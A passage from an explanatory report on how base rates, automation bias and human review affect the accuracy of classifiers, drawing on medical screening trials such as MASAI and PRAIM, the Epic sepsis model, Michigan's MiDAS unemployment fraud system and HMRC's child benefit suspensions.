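False alarms can also make people reject correct advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI tools in turn. Both tools were wrong half the time, but one was balanced and the other named dengue far too often, although the instructions described it as very rare. When participants were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced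 tool but only 12% with the biased one. They were also better at rejecting wrong advice from the biased tool, keeping their own correct answer 75% of the time instead of 58%. Yet they chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before seeing the advice, so distrust did not fully protect them from the tool's bias.

The effect can be weaker in real work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 warnings that two aircraft were too close. About 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond and did not ignore more of the true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they could see the aircraft on their screens. Someone who receives only a score or a still image has less information to judge by.

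### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers judged images of cells with the help of a simulated AI. They misjudged 32% to 35% of the images on which its advice was wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone. A warning that the AI could be wrong made little difference at first. In a second phase, the error rate on these images was 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who hadn't.

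Other experiments report smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the figure understates the risk when the advice is wrong. The experts also corrected 29 errors after seeing the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public switched to a wrong AI identification in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 57% of cases when they could see it and 40% when they could not, but chance could explain the difference.

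The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

People can also fail to notice that a machine has stopped working. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds with an AI described as 96% accurate. The researchers cut the AI's accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten cases to 60%, 50% and zero in the next three. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked about changes.

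Half the participants had to record their own judgement before seeing the advice, which many researchers recommend as a way to keep people thinking. But in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The initial judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, so the later errors came from changing correct answers after seeing the advice.

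People are more careful after noticing an error, but a single success may be enough for them to relax. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked the work of a coding agent, some of which contained defects that passed the available tests. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

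Few experiments have varied the base rate while people worked with AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 78 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with predictions from an AI that was wrong in three of every 40 cases. The proportion of mismatches, or pairs showing two different people, was 50%, 10% or 5%. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but participants leaned towards answering "same" when mismatches were rare. Each participant saw only two mismatches at the lowest rate, so an increase in missed mismatches could easily have gone undetected. In a related experiment, participants' accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong, though the pairs that software misjudges may also be harder for people.

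### When the machine refers a case

Chow's rule for referral and most simulations of it assume that people decide referred cases as well as they would without the machine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. For one group, the system replaced its wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

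| On the predictions marked for withholding | No AI | Predictions shown | Case referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Referral prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

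A rise of this size can cancel the benefit of referral. In the earlier cost example, referring all 590 flags cost 64 units if reviewers were perfect, compared with 100 for dismissing everything. If reviewers missed 31% of the 95 targets referred to them, the cost would be about 93. If they missed 42%, it would be 104, even if they never acted against a non-target. Referring only the 179 highest-scoring flags would still cost about 72.

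The stricter policy may also make reviewers more accurate. Targets make up 1% of all 10,000 cases, 16% of the 590 flags, and 45% of the 179 flags under the stricter policy. That last share is close to the level at which Wolfe's volunteers missed the fewest targets. Fewer false alerts also give reviewers less reason to ignore the classifier. However, the classifier dismisses more targets under the stricter policy.

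A person who approves a machine's actions has the different task of finding the machine's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this monitoring as signal detection, so the reviewer's targets become rarer as the machine improves. Suppose reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe found for tools. If 100 of 1,000 actions are wrong, they miss 16. If the machine improves until only 10 are wrong, they miss three. The improvement is still worthwhile, but reviewers catch 70% of the errors instead of 84%.

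In a laboratory experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007, *On the independence of compliance and reliance*) gave 32 students a monitoring aid that made either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. False alarms hurt overall performance more, partly because students also trusted the aid less when it was silent.

Outside the laboratory, the harm from an inattentive reviewer depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the system takes no action without a response, a reviewer who ignores alerts lets real targets through. Other systems act unless someone objects, as with some Patriot missile crews, and a reviewer who has stopped checking lets the machine act against non-targets. If a wrongful action is 20 times as bad as a miss, using a system that acts by default requires far stronger evidence that people will intervene.

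Laboratory figures are a rough guide to how people perform in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that most search experiments put a target in at least half the trials, whereas breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In many experiments on AI advice, the machine is wrong much more often than a deployed one would be. The advice was wrong in half of von Felten's cases, which gave participants constant reason to be suspicious. People may check a reliable machine even less than those participants did. On the other hand, a clinician with a real patient has more information and more at stake than a volunteer reading a written case. Trials that pair doctors with AI in working screening programmes avoid many of these problems.

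## Clinical trials and follow-up studies: medical screening

Medicine has better evidence about classifiers in real use than any other field. Researchers can randomly assign patients to screening with or without AI, and cancer registries later show who had cancer, including people the screening cleared. London's facial recognition log, by contrast, doesn't record the wanted people the system missed.

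### A low base rate, filtered in stages

Screening programmes test people who have no symptoms, so very few of them have the disease. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography* reviews studies in which screening found cancer in 0.64% to 0.71% of women. In studies that also counted cancers diagnosed over the following year or two, the share was 0.71% to 1.22%.

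Programmes cope with this by filtering in stages. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference discusses the case, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging. Some recalled women then have a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts below, which come from PRAIM, a study of AI in the German programme.

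| Stage | Women | Share with a cancer that the programme found |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 461,818 | 0.6% |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 54,337 | 5% |
| Recalled | 19,330 | 15% |
| Biopsy recommended | 4,824 | 60% |

If nearly all the cancers passed through every stage, the three steps had likelihood ratios of about 9, 3 and 8.5, which multiply to more than 230. No single step had to be that accurate. A mistake at an early step leads to a few minutes of discussion, and a later one means an anxious wait for the woman and perhaps a needle biopsy. A machine that sent women straight from mammogram to surgery would have to reach the combined ratio in one step.

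### The MASAI trial

MASAI is a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to reading with the help of Transpara, a commercial AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the cancers that appeared later.

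Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. Its only autonomous decision was how many radiologists would read each examination. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman or clear her.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
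| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The group had 83 more recalls, and 76 more of its recalls found cancer, so the extra recalls found cancer far more often than the average recall did.

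Part of the benefit may come from changing the base rate radiologists face. Radiologists could see the risk score while reading, and Hernström and colleagues hoped this would help them miss fewer cancers among high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms among the rest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested the same version of Transpara on Norwegian data, where 87% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that share held in Sweden, about 8% of the high-risk women had a cancer that screening found, compared with about 0.1% of the others. The Swedish trial did not separate the effect of seeing the score from the effect of the marks on the images.

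The trial does not support letting Transpara recall women by itself. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. Even if every cancer in the AI group, including those that appeared later, had been in these women, only 11% of them would have had cancer. Radiologists had instructions to recall the 655 women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled 39% of them.

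Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last round. They are the best available measure of what a screening procedure misses. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. That whole range is below the 20% increase that Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. The result therefore shows that screening with AI is not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but not whether it is better.

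The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and, by the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found at screening would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared later, but others might never have appeared, and finding those raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

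Measured sensitivity also depends on how long researchers follow the women screened. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 54% and the first human reader's was 44%. A longer follow-up counts more cancers as missed, including some that may have been invisible or absent on the day of the scan, so these figures are not evidence that British readers are worse than Swedish ones.

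MASAI was also limited because the radiologists knew which group they were reading and all the images came from one make of machine. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, and radiologists who recall more might respond to the AI differently.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger than MASAI but was not randomised. It involved 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, a radiologist could choose to use Vara, software with two AI features. One tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. The other, a "safety net", covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert prompting them to look again. An examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software.

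Letting radiologists choose which software to use caused a serious problem. Some used Vara to quickly read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, given who read them and whether they had the normal tag.

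| | AI, raw | No AI, raw | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Precision of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected, with a plausible range of 5.7% to 30.8%, and no clear change in recalls. In the raw figures, the AI group had more recalls and lower precision. There are good reasons to prefer the adjusted figures. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference almost vanished, as it should. But unlike the MASAI result, the finding that AI raised precision depends on the statistical model.

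The safety-net results show how much human review adds to precision. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about examinations they had just judged unsuspicious, and they accepted 1,077. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the recalled women had cancer. If the software had recalled all 2,233 women itself, its precision would have been at least 9%, and perhaps somewhat higher because some of the rejected alerts may have been correct.

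The normal tag could allow the opposite arrangement, in which the machine only clears people. Radiologists still read the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that had this tag, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert. They recalled 1,905 of the women whose examinations were tagged normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, radiologists would have had 57% fewer to read. Compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower and the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers.

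That calculation leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which could be numerous and will only appear in later follow-up. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives earlier figures showing that the German programme found only about 70% of cancers. An attentive reader might also have found more than the 20. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the group with AI. Automation bias could explain this, but so could differences between the radiologists who chose the software and those who did not. The numbers are also small.

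### Systems that decide alone

Some medical software already clears patients without a doctor. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. If the result is negative, the patient returns for another test in 12 months, and no specialist has to look at the photographs. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

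*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the diagnostic system on 819 patients. It flagged about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and about 10% of the others. About a quarter of the patients had more than mild retinopathy, a high base rate for screening, so roughly 73% of the flags were correct.

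Ordinary clinics can have far fewer patients who need referral. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam et al., 2018) tested a different system on 193 patients at an Australian practice. Only two had disease serious enough to refer. The system found both and wrongly flagged 15 others, so 12% of its flags were right. Its false positive rate was 8%, slightly lower than IDx-DR's in the American trial. Almost all of the difference in precision came from the base rate. The look-alikes included reflections from healthy retinas and marks from a dirty lens, which a clinic can reduce by cleaning the camera.

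IDx-DR did less well in a Dutch diabetes service. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) scored its results on the same patients against two standards for grading the disease, which defined a target differently. Under one standard, the software had a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 86% and a precision of 30%. Under the other, its sensitivity was 91% and its precision was 12%.

A false positive in eye screening leads to an unnecessary specialist visit, so low precision is tolerable if specialists have time. Misses matter more because nobody reviews the negative results. At a low base rate, few negative results are misses, and yearly screening provides another chance to detect the disease, which usually progresses slowly.

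Chest X-rays are a less favourable case. In 2022 ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal X-rays without a radiologist. It leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) estimated how such software would perform in Danish hospitals by running it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients, 72% of whom had an abnormality. The software held back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones.

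The software therefore cleared 130 X-rays in all, and ten of those, or one in 13, were abnormal. The proportion was this high despite a sensitivity of 99.1% because most of these patients were ill. If the software kept the same error rates among people of whom only 5% had an abnormality, about one clearance in 600 would be wrong. It would also clear 27% of the X-rays instead of 8.5%, so software that clears people is both safer and more useful where targets are rare.

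Only one of the software's ten errors involved a critical finding, and the hospitals' own reports had caught only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays. Compared with current practice, the software was very cautious, and a hospital could reasonably accept its errors while still trying to reduce them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software in the United States, released a model in 2018 that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published a thorough test of it. The model only raises alerts, so its errors waste staff attention or leave sick patients unnoticed.

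Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts precision at 12%, so staff would need to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

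Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic took its cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

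The 2021 result describes the original version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits and found that it beat the original at every site and threshold. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues note that the reported results for other models, including COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, have generally been better than those for either version.

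The differences between the four sites matter as much as the average. The last column below follows from the base rate and the precision.

| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | False positive rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 3.5 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 5 |
| Emory (six hospitals) | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 9 |
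| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 14 |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet alerts were more likely to be right at MetroHealth. Using Bayes' rule to combine Michigan's likelihood ratio with MetroHealth's base rate would have predicted a precision of 6% at MetroHealth, less than a third of the true figure. Combining MetroHealth's ratio with Michigan's base rate would have predicted 37% at Michigan, almost three times the true figure.

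The most likely reason is that the two hospitals have different look-alikes. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres whose patients stay longer and have more complicated illnesses, and a very sick patient without sepsis can resemble one who has it. More of MetroHealth's patients come to the emergency department and go home within hours. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and Wong and colleagues think the model works better in that department. The software and its tuning also varied slightly from site to site, so differences between patients may not be the whole explanation.

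The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Even at the better sites, staff who responded to every score above the threshold would check 21 to 35 scores for each one that came within the 12 hours before sepsis began. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### The spectrum effect

Doctors have known about this problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein argued in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* that a test will look better than it is unless researchers try it on a broad range of patients, with and without the disease. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. It separates people with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers quite well. But smokers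 and people with liver disease or an inflamed bowel can also have high levels, and doctors might well want to test these people.

Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that whoever makes the true diagnosis should not know the test result, because it could bias the diagnosis. Sepsis models are especially vulnerable to this bias. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt clinicians to do both, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

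Mariska Leeflang and colleagues later measured how much accuracy varies across many tests. Their review of 23 meta-analyses, mentioned at the start, linked higher prevalence to lower specificity but found no consistent pattern for sensitivity. In some of the meta-analyses, sensitivity or specificity changed by as much as 40 percentage points between the settings with the lowest and highest prevalence.

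Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with a much larger set of 6,909 studies in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, and found that both measures varied with prevalence. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of catching a case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high.

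For example, if a test has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity where disease is rare, those average odds ratios would give it about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity where disease is common. It would catch slightly more cases there, but its false positive rate would double, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to about 8.5.

Prevalence reflects the kind of patients being tested, but does not cause these changes by itself. Doctors refer people to a specialist clinic because they suspect the disease, which filters out those who are easy to rule out. So even the patients without the disease often have symptoms or conditions that resemble it. Those who do have it tend to have more severe cases, which are easier to detect.

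This qualifies the formulas that hold accuracy fixed while the base rate changes. Suppose researchers measure the test above in a clinic, find a likelihood ratio of 8.5, and want to know its precision in a population where 1% have the disease. The formula gives 8%. If the test does better among ordinary people, as the averages suggest, precision is about 14%, still far lower than in the clinic.

Published specificity can instead be too high when a study's comparison group has almost no look-alikes, as in the earlier example with orthopaedic patients. Murad and colleagues excluded studies that had chosen sick and healthy participants separately, so their averages don't measure this error. Nobody can tell whether a published specificity is too high or too low for a new setting without knowing who the study's non-targets were.

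One of Leeflang's meta-analyses, on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, shows that the effect can be large enough to change a decision. In settings where about 30% of patients had a clot, the likelihood ratio was about 18, and a positive scan meant an 89% chance of a clot. Where 57% had one, the ratio was only 6.2. A doctor who applied that lower ratio in a setting with 30% prevalence would have put the chance at 73% instead of 89%. Yet only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that Murad and colleagues analysed discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

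Changes in equipment or population can also shift a model's scores. Google's breast-screening system needed a new threshold when researchers ran it live at 12 British sites. Transpara's makers had set it to give its top score to about 10% of women, but in MASAI it gave that score to 7%. A hospital can check for such a shift within days of switching a system on, because the check doesn't require the true diagnoses.

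### Overdiagnosis

Cancer screening can harm a patient by finding a real target, which this report has so far counted as a success. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms before the person died of something else. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The result is a true positive, but the patient may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit.

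Doctors usually cannot tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone they diagnose. Instead, they look at the kinds of cancer a programme finds. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, some of which would never become invasive. After adjustment, AI-supported reading in PRAIM found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of that increase was carcinoma in situ. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could have been chance.

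MASAI's results are more encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, and none of those 23 was of the lowest grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took the number of small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But overdiagnosed cancers also tend to be small tumours that have not spread. Hernström and colleagues counted 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers as grade I, the least aggressive kind.

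The value of the trial's extra recalls therefore depends on how many of these cancers would eventually have done harm. If all 76 would have, 83 extra recalls were a small burden for the benefit. If every extra in situ and grade I cancer was harmless, which is an extreme assumption, only 20 of the extra cancers were worth finding. The true number is presumably between 20 and 76.

Overdiagnosis also changes when it is worth acting. Earlier, acting on a flag was worthwhile if the odds that it was a target exceeded W/M, the harm of a wrongful action divided by the harm of a miss. Let h be the share of real targets that would do harm if left alone. If treating a harmless cancer is as bad as acting on a non-target, P × h replaces P, the probability that the flag is a target. In PRAIM, 64.5% of the biopsies in the AI group found cancer. If, for illustration, a fifth of those cancers were harmless,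 52% of the biopsies would have found something worth treating. This calculation still understates the harm of overdiagnosis, because a woman with a harmless cancer goes on to treatment, unlike a woman whose biopsy finds nothing.

A more sensitive classifier can make the problem worse. Once a screening programme finds nearly all the dangerous cancers, most of the additional cancers it detects must be ones that are not dangerous. Sensitivity and precision may then both rise without any benefit to patients.

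The next rounds of screening will better distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI only finds cancers sooner, the number found in the ordinary screening group should catch up as the remaining cancers appear at the next round or between rounds. If the gap persists for many years, the difference is overdiagnosis. After two years, the AI group in MASAI had about 420 cancers and the ordinary screening group about 355, including those that appeared after screening. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM has yet reported whether fewer women die of breast cancer with AI screening.

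## Operating records: fraud detection in banking and public benefits

Fraud detection produces far more records than medical screening, but fewer of them are followed up. A bank usually hears about a fraud it missed, because the customer complains, but it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. A benefits agency has the opposite problem, since it investigates the people it flags and rarely checks the rest.

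### Card payments and money laundering

When someone pays by card, software scores the payment within milliseconds, using details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's recent spending. The bank approves payments with low scores and blocks those with the highest. For scores in between, it checks with the customer, for example by texting a code or asking for confirmation in an app. This is a form of referral to someone who usually knows already whether the payment is genuine.

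Suppose that one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, and that the software flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of honest payments. Among a million payments, it flags 400 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments, so only 7% of its flags are right, even with a likelihood ratio of 160. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the bank does with a flag. Under the cost rule, the bank should text every flagged customer if an unnecessary text is a hundredth as bad as a missed fraud. If an unnecessary block is a fifth as bad, the bank should block only payments with more than a one-in-six chance of being fraudulent, so a flag alone doesn't justify a block.

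A text also does little lasting harm, because an honest customer can answer it and complete the payment, whereas a frozen account can make someone miss a rent payment before the bank corrects the mistake. But the text protects customers only if they know something is wrong, because someone a fraudster has talked into sending money will confirm the payment.

Banks also screen for money laundering, and most of the resulting alerts are reportedly false. A bank generally cannot check an alert by asking the customer, because a warning could help a launderer hide the money. Instead, staff investigate and either close the alert or report the customer to the authorities. The bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was correct. A "false positive rate" for these alerts may therefore be the share that investigators closed, which could include some actual laundering and doesn't measure the share of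 innocent customers flagged.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in about 2013 to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It could accuse a claimant, decide the case and collect the money without anyone looking at the file. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the steps. When an employer's records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, was found guilty of intentional fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.

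The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and part of their wages. One woman who had not answered a questionnaire in her online account owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93% wrong. Applying that rate to every case would give about 50,000 false accusations, but the reviewed cases may not have been typical. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a minimum of 20,000, which is 37% of the 53,633. It also reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding.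 People who appeal are not a random sample of those accused, so that rate cannot be applied to every case either.

The number of fully automatic findings is harder to establish. The companies that helped to build MiDAS argued that staff had taken part in the plaintiffs' cases, and an examiner had opened the case of the woman who owed $34,475. But staff had to apply the same decision rules as the software, so they could not correct errors in those rules, which required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. The court held that the plaintiffs could sue whether or not software had handled every step.

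The sources do not give the base rate of intentional fraud among the people MiDAS examined, so we cannot calculate from them how many of the errors were due to fraud being rare. Look-alikes were clearly a large part of the problem. MiDAS was meant to detect intentional fraud, but an honest mistake on a form can produce the same discrepancy. According to the court, MiDAS had no programming to tell the two apart. Better wage records would not have solved this, because they do not show what a claimant intended.

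Some of the discrepancies may also have come from how the agency itself handled the data. A consultant advised it to spread a person's earnings evenly over time when the employer did not reply and the claimant had no credible earnings records. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming.

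Weak appeal rights then allowed these errors to stand. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many did not learn of the accusation until after the deadline. Some notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. The agency also did not tell claimants in the notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason. The same consultant had recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions, but the agency did not follow that advice.

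The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle an earlier lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the automated findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) allowed the accused to seek damages for breaches of the state constitution. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the vote was 4–3 and that about 40,000 workers could sue. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the resulting $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each.

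In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled instead for two agency supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law. By then the case covered only claims in which the state had offered several procedural protections before taking any benefits away, so Sutton was not approving everything MiDAS had done.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

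About 6.9 million families in the United Kingdom receive child benefit. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but they may not have to confirm their eligibility again until the child turns 16. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, therefore began to search travel records for claimants who had emigrated. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, investigated the results in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

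HMRC started with a pilot in 2024 that gives an unusually clear view of the base rate because it used a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office, the interior ministry, used airline data to identify those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. After HMRC removed a few exceptions, such as government employees posted overseas, 4,183 matches remained. HMRC eventually classed 2,245 of these people, or 1.1% of the original sample, as ineligible.

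The other 1,938 were either eligible or had UK employment records that led HMRC to drop the case. They were about 1% of the claimants not found ineligible. Because the base rate was also close to 1%, this false positive rate meant that 46% of the matches were wrong. For 90% of the matches to be right, the false positive rate would have had to be about one in 800.

Staff cleared 527 people by checking tax records for UK wages before HMRC contacted them. HMRC then suspended the payments of the remaining 3,656 and asked for proof that they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible and took this as support for suspending payments immediately.

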